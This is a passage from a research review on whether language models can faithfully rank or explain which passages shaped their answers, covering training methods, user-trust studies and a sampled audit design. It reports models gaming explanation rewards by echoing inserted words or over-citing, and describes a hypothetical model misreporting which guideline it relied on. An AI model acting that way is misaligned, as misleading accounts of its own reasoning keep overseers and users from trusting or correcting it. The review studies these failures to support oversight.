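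*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for self-knowledge in ordinary explanations. In its experiments, 18 models made decisions from short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their decisions. Other models then predicted what each model would decide about a similar profile. Reading the model's own explanation removed 11–37% of the predictors' errors, and it helped more than reading an explanation from a different model that had made the same decision, even when that model was stronger. However, 5–15% of the explanations misled every predictor. The advantage of a model's own explanations could also come from general views that the model acts on, like the preferences in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, rather than from knowledge of how it reached a particular decision.

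Without special training, current models seem poor at reporting what changed a particular answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven frontier models could report when a user's suggestion had changed their answer. The models' balanced accuracy was only 0.50–0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

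*Context or Knowledge* doesn't resolve this disagreement. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, depend causally on the internal state it describes, not rely on clues in the visible output, and come from a representation of that state rather than a direct translation of it into words. The copying experiments are good evidence that the second and third conditions are met. They don't settle whether the fourth is met, and they can't test the first because the runs were filtered.

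A report can also depend on internal state and still contain only what an outsider could work out. In the France example, anyone who saw the document, question and answer could have given the same four source reports. A test of privileged access would need cases where those texts are identical but the source differs. For example, two models could both read that the capital is Paris and answer "Paris", one by following the document and the other from memory.

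## Training and checks that make stated rankings more accurate

Without special training, models are poor at reporting what changed a particular answer, but Li and colleagues showed in hint experiments that models can learn to do it better. To train a model this way, researchers insert or remove text, record whether the answer changes, and teach the model to report the result.

One way is to train the model to imitate examples built from measurements of what influenced its answers. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its examples from the word that an attribution method rates as most influential. It calls the resulting explanations "pseudo-faithful" because the method only estimates which word mattered. Another way is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own explanation and is rewarded if the explanation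 agrees with the measurement.

### Rewarding explanations that name what changed the answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to mention an inserted piece of text if it had changed their answer, and to leave it out otherwise. In their illustration, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model is asked why. It answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly", the answer changes to taking credit, so a faithful explanation should now bring up the secrecy. The reward needs two yes-or-no measurements:

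influence I = 1 if the insertion changes the answer, otherwise 0

mention M = 1 if the explanation names the insertion, otherwise 0

reward = 1 if M = I, otherwise 0

The insertion had changed the model's answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn the reward only half the time.

Some insertions were single random words, mostly adverbs, and others were opinions favouring a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Each model was trained on up to 6,000 examples with one kind of insertion, using questions about pairs of sentences and about social situations. The model wrote 16 explanations per prompt, and training made those with higher rewards more likely. A run took about 60 hours on one graphics card.

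The table shows the correlation between influence and mention on each test set. The new tasks were two sets of common-sense questions that the researchers kept out of training.

| Insertion and tasks tested | Llama, untrained | Llama, trained on words | Llama, trained on opinions | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained on words | Qwen, trained on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, familiar tasks | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.178 | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.208 |
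| Words, new tasks | −0.073 | 0.070 | 0.108 | 0.069 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| Opinions, familiar tasks | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.664 | 0.058 | 0.069 | 0.607 |
| Opinions, new tasks | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.246 | 0.048 | 0.138 | 0.691 |

If the two kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.664 means that mention and influence agree in about 83% of cases. What the models learned about opinions carried over to new tasks, very well for Qwen and partly for Llama. What they learned about random words hardly carried over at all. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was also weak. The clearest case is Llama, which improved from 0.048 to 0.178 on words after training on opinions. (The paper's text gives this result the other way round, but in its results table training on words barely helped Llama with opinions.)

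In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. This raised Qwen's correlation on random words from 0.239 to 0.552, but models trained this way still tended to leave influential insertions out of their explanations.

Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether training made the answers less accurate, but they did check for two crude ways of earning the reward. The explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, which lowers the risk of naming it by accident. The explanations didn't copy more of the prompt.

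These checks don't catch the simpler trick of repeating the inserted word without giving it any role. In one of the paper's examples, adding "tutorially" to an answer option changed Llama's choice. The trained model explained that a character would want to give directions without worrying whether they were "organized in a tutorially fashion", and received the full reward. In another example, the inserted word was "smilingly". Untrained Qwen cited whether the person was smiling as a reason for its answer, but received no reward because it hadn't used the exact word. A version trained on opinions wrote "smilingly" and received the reward. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from repeating words, and the paper doesn't show how much.

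### Testing whether an explanation helps a reader

It is harder for a model to earn a reward by repetition if someone has to use its explanation. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a second model a question with the first model's reasoning and answer, and had it predict the first model's answer to an altered version of the question. The reasoning earned a reward if the prediction was right. In most experiments, the original question contained a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the altered version left it out. When the reasoning misled the second model, the first model rewrote it up to ten times, then trained on a version that led to a correct prediction.

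On one set of questions about sentence pairs, the second model recognised 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After training, it recognised 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. Training also worked much better than prompting for faithful reasoning. With Qwen3-235B, it beat the best of four prompts by 25 points on a combined score for catching real influence and avoiding false alarms. Training usually lowered accuracy on the task itself by one or two points.

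The method did little for cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The combined score for these rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. Retrieved passages can also count against an answer. If a fourth passage dated the stone bridge to 1934, a model that still answered "1931" might misreport that passage's effect even after this kind of training.

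### Rewarding citations that pass a removal test

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, worked with retrieved or supplied documents, so their experiment is closer to passage rankings. Their model writes a statement r and then cites a set of sentences E from the context C. The reward compares the probability of the same statement in two altered prompts, one with only the cited sentences and one with everything else:

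reward = log P(r | only E) − log P(r | C without E)

A high reward means that the cited text is enough to produce the statement and that the statement becomes unlikely without it. Applied to whole passages in the bridge example, with the probabilities given earlier for "1931", the formula gives:

| Cited | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.85 |
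| A | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.25 |
| A, C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| A, B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.50 |

Passages A and C together are the shortest complete evidence, but citing all three passages gets six times the reward. The formula gives the highest reward for citing everything whenever no passage makes the answer less likely, because adding a passage to the citation can only raise the first term and lower the second.

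Chuang and colleagues limited the length of citations. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could already cite, sampled ten citations for each statement, and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model on about 2,000 pairs of responses that made the same statements, one with better citations than the other. Where the better citation was longer, they padded the worse one with random nearby sentences so that the model couldn't learn simply to cite more.

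Averaged over five datasets, the citation F1 score rose from 73.8 to 77.9 after training, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose the best of ten citations. Answer correctness hardly changed (69.6 before, 69.8 after). In a version that needed no outside citation examples, correctness fell from 71.7 to 64.6, but the drop came from an earlier stage that taught the model to cite, not from training with the reward. GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported the statements. Rewarding influence therefore improved support, but the scores don't measure how much more faithful the citations became.

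Without padding, the model learned to cite more, and the average citation across all five datasets grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens. F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5, whereas with padding it rose to 71.5. Even with padding, when the model was trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195.2 tokens and nearly all of the gain disappeared.

### How the rewards could apply to rankings

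No published study appears to have trained a model to rank its passages by measured influence, so both of the following adaptations are proposals. The first extends the reward that Cheah and colleagues used. The model answers, then ranks its passages, and a program compares the ranking with leave-one-out scores or Shapley values:

reward = (pairs in the measured order − pairs in the opposite order) / pairs that clearly differ in influence

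Leaving out pairs with nearly equal influence avoids rewarding the model for matching noise. The program needs to measure influence only once per answer, because it can use the same scores to grade every ranking the model tries. But the choice of measure would determine what the model learns. In the bridge example, the ranking A, B, C earns −1 with leave-one-out and +1 with Shapley values.

The second proposal applies the SelfCite reward at every cut through the ranking. For k passages:

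reward = average over j from 1 to k − 1 of [log P(a | q, top j passages) − log P(a | q, the other passages)]

The model can't gain by citing more passages, because each cut fixes the number on either side. In the bridge example, the ranking A, B, C earns 0.30, while A, C, B earns 0 and C, A, B earns −0.30. The reward is therefore higher when B is second, although B only repeats A. This reward also takes more compute, since each ranking of ten passages needs up to 18 runs of its own.

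The results for random words are a reason to be cautious about either proposal. The models could still recognise the opinions in new tasks, perhaps because the opinions came from a few fixed templates. Passages have no such template and are more like the random words in this respect, so a model might learn to rank passages on its training subjects without improving on others.

### When training changes the answers

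Training rewards the report, but the same parameters also produce the answer, so training can change both. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) measured this with Qwen3-8B in *Introspective Coupling*. Using measurements made before training, they trained the model to predict whether and how its answers to multiple-choice questions would change without a hint. By the end, its answers with and without the hint both matched the original ones in only about 54% of cases. Adding a penalty for changing the answers raised this to about 86%.

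Because the labels record influence measured before training, they describe the original model rather than the trained one. Li and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to explain the original model. It is a bigger problem for Cheah and colleagues, who also measured influence before training. They acknowledge that part of their gain may come from the model's answers moving closer to the old labels. They also describe their evaluation inconsistently, saying in one place that it uses the trained model's decisions and in another that it uses the original model's.

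Guo and colleagues found that a model can still learn to describe its new behaviour from old labels. In the version with the penalty, the explanations fitted the model's current answers better than the original answers used in training. Where the two differed, the explanation matched the current answers 79% of the time on the hint questions, 82% on moral judgments of Reddit posts and 63% on refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old answers better. Labels from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, also worked, although the share of correct explanations fell from 88% to 69%. If this holds for rankings, researchers might not have to remeasure every passage's influence as training proceeds. But each model learned only one narrow task, and an experiment with different learning rates didn't fit the researchers' account of when the effect occurs.

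A model could also earn more reward by becoming easier to explain. If it relied on a single passage for every answer, its passages would be easy to rank, but it would do worse on questions that need several. Guo and colleagues looked for this kind of change and didn't find it. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the changed model, and it was right 78.5% of the time. The changed model was right equally often about the original, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn.

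In two of their eight main comparisons, Hase and Potts found some evidence that the second model's predictions improved because the first model's answers had become more predictable. Both comparisons used closely related questions instead of cues, such as the same question reversed or asked about something else. The second model's predictions improved even when it was given only the answer, without the reasoning. The first model might simply have become more consistent, which is not a fault but is different from explaining itself better.

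A study of rankings could test for both problems by measuring accuracy and the spread of influence across passages before and after training. It could also grade the rankings with a measure not used in the reward. For example, a model trained on leave-one-out should also do well when researchers change a fact in a passage instead of removing the passage. If its score rose only on leave-one-out, the model would have learned little beyond how to pass that test.

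### Checks that need no training

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can ask it for several rankings and check whether the rankings agree, or ask how confident it is. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* tests both checks on 226 search queries with 100 passages each. The models in the paper only rank by relevance, so the checks predict how well a ranking matches human relevance labels, not whether it is faithful.

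For the first check, each model produced one ranking with its most probable choices and 20 more with random sampling. One of the agreement measures gives more weight to the top of the list. If A_d is the share of passages that two rankings have in common among their first d, the agreement over the first k places is:

agreement = Σ 0.9^(d−1) A_d / Σ 0.9^(d−1), for d from 1 to k

For three passages, the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B have an agreement of 0.83. The agreement between A, B, C and B, A, C is lower, at 0.63, because they differ on which passage comes first.

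The Spearman correlation between this agreement and ranking quality was 0.34 to 0.39 for the four models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Low agreement therefore gives some warning of a bad ranking, but the warning is unreliable. Agreement can be low for a good ranking if many passages are relevant and the model puts different ones on top each time, and it can be high for a bad ranking if the model repeats the same mistake.

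Stated confidence was much less useful. The three Qwen2.5 models mostly reported confidence above 0.8, even when predicting the share of relevant passages in their top ten, which averaged 0.35 to 0.39. Larger models were no better. Asking for confidence did little harm to the ranking.

Training made stated confidence more informative. One version of Qwen2.5-7B was trained to predict a quality score for its ranking, and another to mark each of its top passages as relevant or not. Their predictions correlated with actual quality at 0.56 and 0.55, compared with 0.49 for the much larger Qwen3-32B judging each passage separately. The version that predicted a score was still far too confident, with an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.19 for the version that marked passages. Much of the training data came from Qwen3-32B's relevance judgments, which were too generous.

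No one has tested whether either check can detect a confabulated ranking. Researchers could measure how much each passage influenced the answer, for a few hundred answers, and check whether rankings with high agreement or confidence match the measured influence better. They could also train the confidence score on that match instead of on relevance, so that the model learns to predict when its account of an answer is likely to be wrong.

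## Arguments for and against pursuing the approach

Asking the model to rank the passages it used takes less computation than any other way of getting an account of an answer's sources. The model can add the ranking to its answer, which takes a few dozen tokens for ten passages, or give it in a second call, which requires reading the passages again. The user needs neither the model's weights nor its token probabilities, so this works on closed models. Leave-one-out, which reruns the model with each passage removed in turn, also works on closed models, but ten passages require ten extra runs per answer, and each run uses many tokens if the model reasons at length.

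If the model's weights are open, using attention may be a better choice, because after its initial training AT2 takes less computation per answer than one extra run of the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 worked about as well when they trained it on general instructions as when they trained it on the task at hand. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, they also kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than when they chose the passages with 32 random removals per question. Li et al. (2026), in *Attributing Response to Context*, report another efficient method that needs neither gradients nor a separate model of the removals.

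The case for using attention to rank passages depends on AT2's training, since plain attention weights ranked passages poorly in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on model-specific utility. That training may be worthwhile for a busy service but not for someone with a few hundred questions. No study appears to have compared AT2 with stated rankings on the same answers. For now, an operator with open weights has more reason to trust AT2 than stated rankings as a measure of influence, because AT2 was trained on measurements of influence. Stated rankings make most sense for models whose weights the user can't see.

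### Judging the passages together

Unlike a method that scores each passage separately, a model that ranks a whole list processes the passages together. It could therefore detect that passage C identifies which bridge the question refers to, or that passage B repeats passage A.

Models choose better from a full list. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 54.0 (F1) for identifying useful passages when it saw all 20 together, compared with 46.1 when it judged them one at a time. The other three models gained between 2.4 and 7.1 points. But the benchmark tests each passage's usefulness separately, so these gains can't come from recognising passages that work only in combination. Comparing passages side by side may make weak ones easier to reject. However, when none of the passages was useful, models that saw the full list were especially likely to select some anyway.

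A more basic objection is that there may be no single correct order to report when passages duplicate each other, as A and B do. One reply is to define the order so that it takes duplicates into account. The model could rank each passage by how much it adds to the passages already above it:

next passage = the passage i with the largest v(S with i) − v(S), where S is the set already ranked

Web search engines do something similar when they diversify their results, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Relevance*. With the bridge probabilities given earlier, A comes first because it adds 0.5. C then adds 0.2, and B adds nothing. Starting with B gives B, C, A, which is just as good because the top two passages in either order bring the probability of "1931" to 0.9, the same as all three together.

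This rule fails when two passages are useless alone but give the answer together. Neither adds anything at the first step, so the rule can't distinguish them from irrelevant text. A model could instead report groups of passages, such as "C, together with either A or B". That would describe the bridge case better than any ranking, but it would be harder to score automatically, and there seems to be no test of whether models can report such groups accurately.

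### Teaching search systems what a generator needs

Developers mostly train search systems to find relevant passages, but relevance only imperfectly predicts whether a passage will improve an answer. If language models could identify which passages improved their answers, developers could use that information to train search systems.

A relevant passage can make a model's answer worse. In an example from *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026), Llama 3 8B correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as the winner of the most NBA MVP awards when it had no passages, but got the answer wrong when given a relevant passage that mentioned a record six awards and left out his name. Tian and colleagues also tested five existing methods of predicting how well a search has gone, using 3,610 questions and the top two passages for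 each. The predictions had correlations of between −0.06 and 0.20 with how much the passages improved the answer. These methods only estimate relevance, so the weak correlations may be partly due to inaccurate estimates.

*Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to training a search component on a model's stated judgments. For each of 100,000 search queries, Qwen3-32B read 20 passages, drafted an answer and listed the passages it judged useful. The researchers trained UtilityQwen, a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, to imitate both the draft answers and the selections. For comparison, they trained a second small model, RankQwen, to imitate Qwen3-32B's relevance rankings.

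Each small model then processed 100 retrieved passages per question in overlapping batches of 20. UtilityQwen started with the retriever's top passages and carried up to ten of its selections into the next batch, so that each new draft could use the best evidence so far. The table shows F1 scores for the final answers. For RankQwen, it shows the best result from eight cutoffs between the top five and the top 100 passages.

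| Generator and questions | RankQwen, best cutoff | UtilityQwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 49.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 54.3 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 59.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 60.6 | 61.0 |

The differences were statistically significant on HotpotQA, where answers need several passages, but not on Natural Questions. UtilityQwen also took 3.4 hours to process the HotpotQA questions, compared with 11.2 hours for RankQwen. But unlike RankQwen, UtilityQwen judges usefulness, drafts an answer and decides how many passages to keep. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so deciding how many passages to keep may contribute as much to the gain as judging usefulness.

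Another approach is to rewrite the passages so that a generator can use them more easily. In *Relevance to Utility*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model called R2U to do this. A 70-billion-parameter model first rewrote each passage while working towards an answer. The researchers kept the rewritten passages, discarded the reasoning and answers that followed, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to produce similar text. They then trained it further on pairs of passage sets, one that had led to a correct answer and one that had not. Some of the successful sets contained passages that were only partly informative alone, which supports the case for judging passages together.

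With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, R2U raised the average F1 score over four datasets from 50.1 to 58.9, while the best competing method, a relevance ranker, reached 51.1. The improvement was much smaller on two question sets with web pages as sources, where average accuracy rose from 50.4% to 51.9%. These gains are only indirect evidence for learning from rankings, because R2U doesn't rank anything and a rewriter can do part of the generator's work by combining facts. Rewriting also makes auditing harder, because the generator no longer reads the original source.

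In both projects, the small model learned from a model larger than the generator, so neither shows that a generator can report which passages it needs. The objection is that models seem to judge mostly how useful a passage is in general, since weaker models often did better with passages chosen by a stronger model than with those they chose themselves.

A search system that serves many generators may do better to learn which passages are generally useful than to tailor them to one model. In their work on model-specific utility, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B answered 74.6% of Natural Questions correctly from passages that had proved useful to it, but only 55.0% from passages that had proved useful to Llama, which was worse than the 58.4% it scored with the retriever's unfiltered list. The passages selected for Llama probably left out facts that Llama already knew and Qwen didn't.

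When a search system serves only one generator, developers can train it on the quality of the generator's answers instead of on the generator's stated rankings. Rank4Gen did this, and in the 2026 version of R2U, Kim and colleagues also describe training signals based on how much the rewritten text improved the generator's answer. Stated rankings could still provide extra training data with little extra work if developers shuffle the passages first. Otherwise, if the generator favours early passages, the search system would learn to repeat its own order.

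### A short list for people to check

A reader is more likely to check three passages than ten. *MegaMem*, a system for searching very large collections of text, completes its answer and then uses a separate step to keep only the documents that directly support the answer's claims. This step cut the average number of reported documents from 5.00 to 2.31 and left the quality of the answers unchanged (*MegaMem*, 2026).

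Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested whether a few passages are enough for people to catch mistakes. Participants judged whether facts that a language model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals were correct. The researchers had made about 30% of the facts wrong. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs picked by a search program, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. People with three paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the full article, and faster. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more of the model's answers and caught fewer errors. For complex answers, the full article may be the safer choice.

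A stated ranking can point the reader to a few original passages, but it is also a model's account of its own answer, like the explanations that misled people. The explanations in this experiment may have been unusually persuasive, because the model was prompted to justify even wrong answers. For some of the wrong answers, it instead explained why they were incorrect.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when the model's answer was wrong, participants were right 31.8% of the time if they saw only sources, 17.2% if they saw only an explanation, 23.1% if they saw both, and 21.8% if they saw neither. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that a system should show the top passages without explaining why the model chose them.

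In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of RAG answers, one of them deliberately weaker, and asked which they trusted more. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. The explanations listed supporting passages, linked individual statements to passages, or pointed out missing topics.

An ordinary list of sources would have a smaller effect than the one measured here, because the explanation for many of the weaker answers was a plain warning that the answer had no traceable origin. All the explanations were also true. A false ranking could move trust just as far in the wrong direction, and a reader would have no warning. One worker preferred an answer partly because its "quoted sources look authoritative", and a confabulated ranking can look authoritative too.

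Many readers won't check the sources. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), earlier studies found that sources made people more confident in a chatbot's answers, but that people often didn't open the links. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six models cited at least one web page in 85% to 98% of their answers, and warns that citations can create an illusion of evidence. A numbered ranking looks more precise than a citation and may strengthen that illusion. No published study seems to have tested this by showing people false passage rankings.

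Better design can address part of this objection. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), readers could expand a citation first to an excerpt and then to the evidence that the excerpt cites. They wrote substantially better corrections of AI-generated claims than people using a system for chatting with papers, with about the same effort. A system that ranks passages could similarly show the key sentence of each top passage next to the claim, along with any passage that contradicts the answer.

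Even a careful reader can check only whether the top-ranked passages support the answer. To find out what influenced the answer, an overseer has to run the model again.

### Uses that need a helpful ranking and uses that need a faithful one

How much this matters depends on what the ranking is for. The table lists some common uses and a way to test a ranking for each.

| Use | What the ranking has to get right | Test |
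|---|---|---|
| Trimming the prompt | Keep the passages that a good answer needs | Compare accuracy before and after trimming |
| Training a search system | Put useful passages above useless ones | Answer new questions with the trained system |
| Suggesting what to read first | Put supporting passages near the top | Compare the passages with the answer |
| Finding the cause of a mistake | Name the passage that misled the model | Remove that passage and run the model again |
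| Auditing, or paying publishers for influence | Reflect each passage's actual influence | Measure influence on a random sample |

Trimming the prompt is the easiest use of a ranking to justify. In the UtilityQwen experiments, Llama's F1 score on HotpotQA fell from 49.7 with RankQwen's top five passages to 43.6 with all 100, so leaving out poor passages can help a lot. The order of the remaining passages matters less for trimming. A ranking can also be wrong about how the model reached its first answer and still be good for trimming, as long as the right passages stay in the prompt.

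Using the ranking to find the cause of a mistake falls in between. A developer can remove the top-ranked passage and see whether the mistake disappears. If the ranking is right, this takes one extra run instead of ten. If it's wrong, the developer has lost one run and can try the next passage. The ranking only has to be better than a guess, because the developer checks it before acting on it.

An auditor who only reads the ranked list has no safeguard against a ranking that misreports which passages the model used. Suppose a hospital's system retrieves a current guideline and a withdrawn one, and both recommend the same dose. The model takes the dose from the withdrawn guideline but ranks the current one first. The answer is correct and the top passage supports it, so neither reading the passage nor testing the system's accuracy would reveal a problem. The hospital would not learn that its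 system relies on withdrawn guidelines until the two documents disagreed and a patient got the wrong dose.

### A sampled audit

An operator can collect stated rankings for every answer and measure influence for only a few of them. This keeps most of the cost advantage and shows how often the rankings are wrong. It could work as follows:

1. The model answers every query and ranks its passages. The operator stores the answer, the ranking, the passages in their original order and the version of the model.
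2. After the answers are complete, a program picks a random sample. The model can't know in advance which rankings the operator will check.
3. For each sampled answer, the operator removes every passage in turn, runs the model again and records how much the answer changes.
4. The operator compares the results with the ranking, using a rule fixed beforehand. For example, a ranking fails if removing some passage outside its top three changes the answer more than removing any passage inside it.
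5. The operator publishes the failure rate, the size of the sample and the rule, and repeats the audit whenever the model or the search system changes.

If a service handles 10,000 queries with ten passages each, testing every answer by removing one passage at a time would take 100,000 extra runs. Testing a 2% sample of 200 queries would take 2,000 extra runs, adding 20% to the original 10,000. This assumes one run per removal. If the operator can see only the text of the answers and the model answers partly at random, each removal needs several runs, and the operator also has to repeat the unchanged prompt to measure how much the answer varies by itself.

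Suppose that no single removal changes the answer for 40 of the 200 queries, and that 40 of the other 160 rankings fail. The published failure rate is then 25%. Its 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 160) = 0.067

The true rate is probably between about 18% and 32%. Halving this margin of error would require sampling four times as many queries, or 8,000 extra runs. Because the margin depends almost entirely on the sample size, a service with a million queries could get the same precision from the same 2,000 runs, which would add only 0.2% to its costs.

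The 40 queries where no removal had an effect need a separate test, because removing one passage at a time misses duplicated evidence. The operator can remove the top three passages together, which takes 40 more runs. If the answer changes, the top three include passages that could substitute for one another, like A and B in the bridge example. If it doesn't, the operator can remove all ten. If the answer still doesn't change, it may have come from parametric knowledge, although the model could still have used a passage in the original run.

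Estimating Shapley values from 20 random orders would treat duplicates more evenly, but it would take up to 36,400 runs for the same 200 queries. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2026) describes a method that reduces the number of runs by choosing each removal based on earlier results. It needed up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods without losing accuracy.

Users can't tell from the published rate whether a particular ranking is right, because the rate describes the rankings as a group. It may also hide differences between subjects. If only 20 of the sampled queries are medical, a failure rate of 25% among them has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so an operator who wants a reliable figure for medical questions has to sample more of them.

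A random sample can miss rare problems. If one answer in 1,000 depends on a withdrawn guideline, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no such answer. The hospital could therefore also test every answer whose prompt includes a withdrawn guideline by removing only that document and running the model once more. It should report these results separately because the answers are not a random sample.
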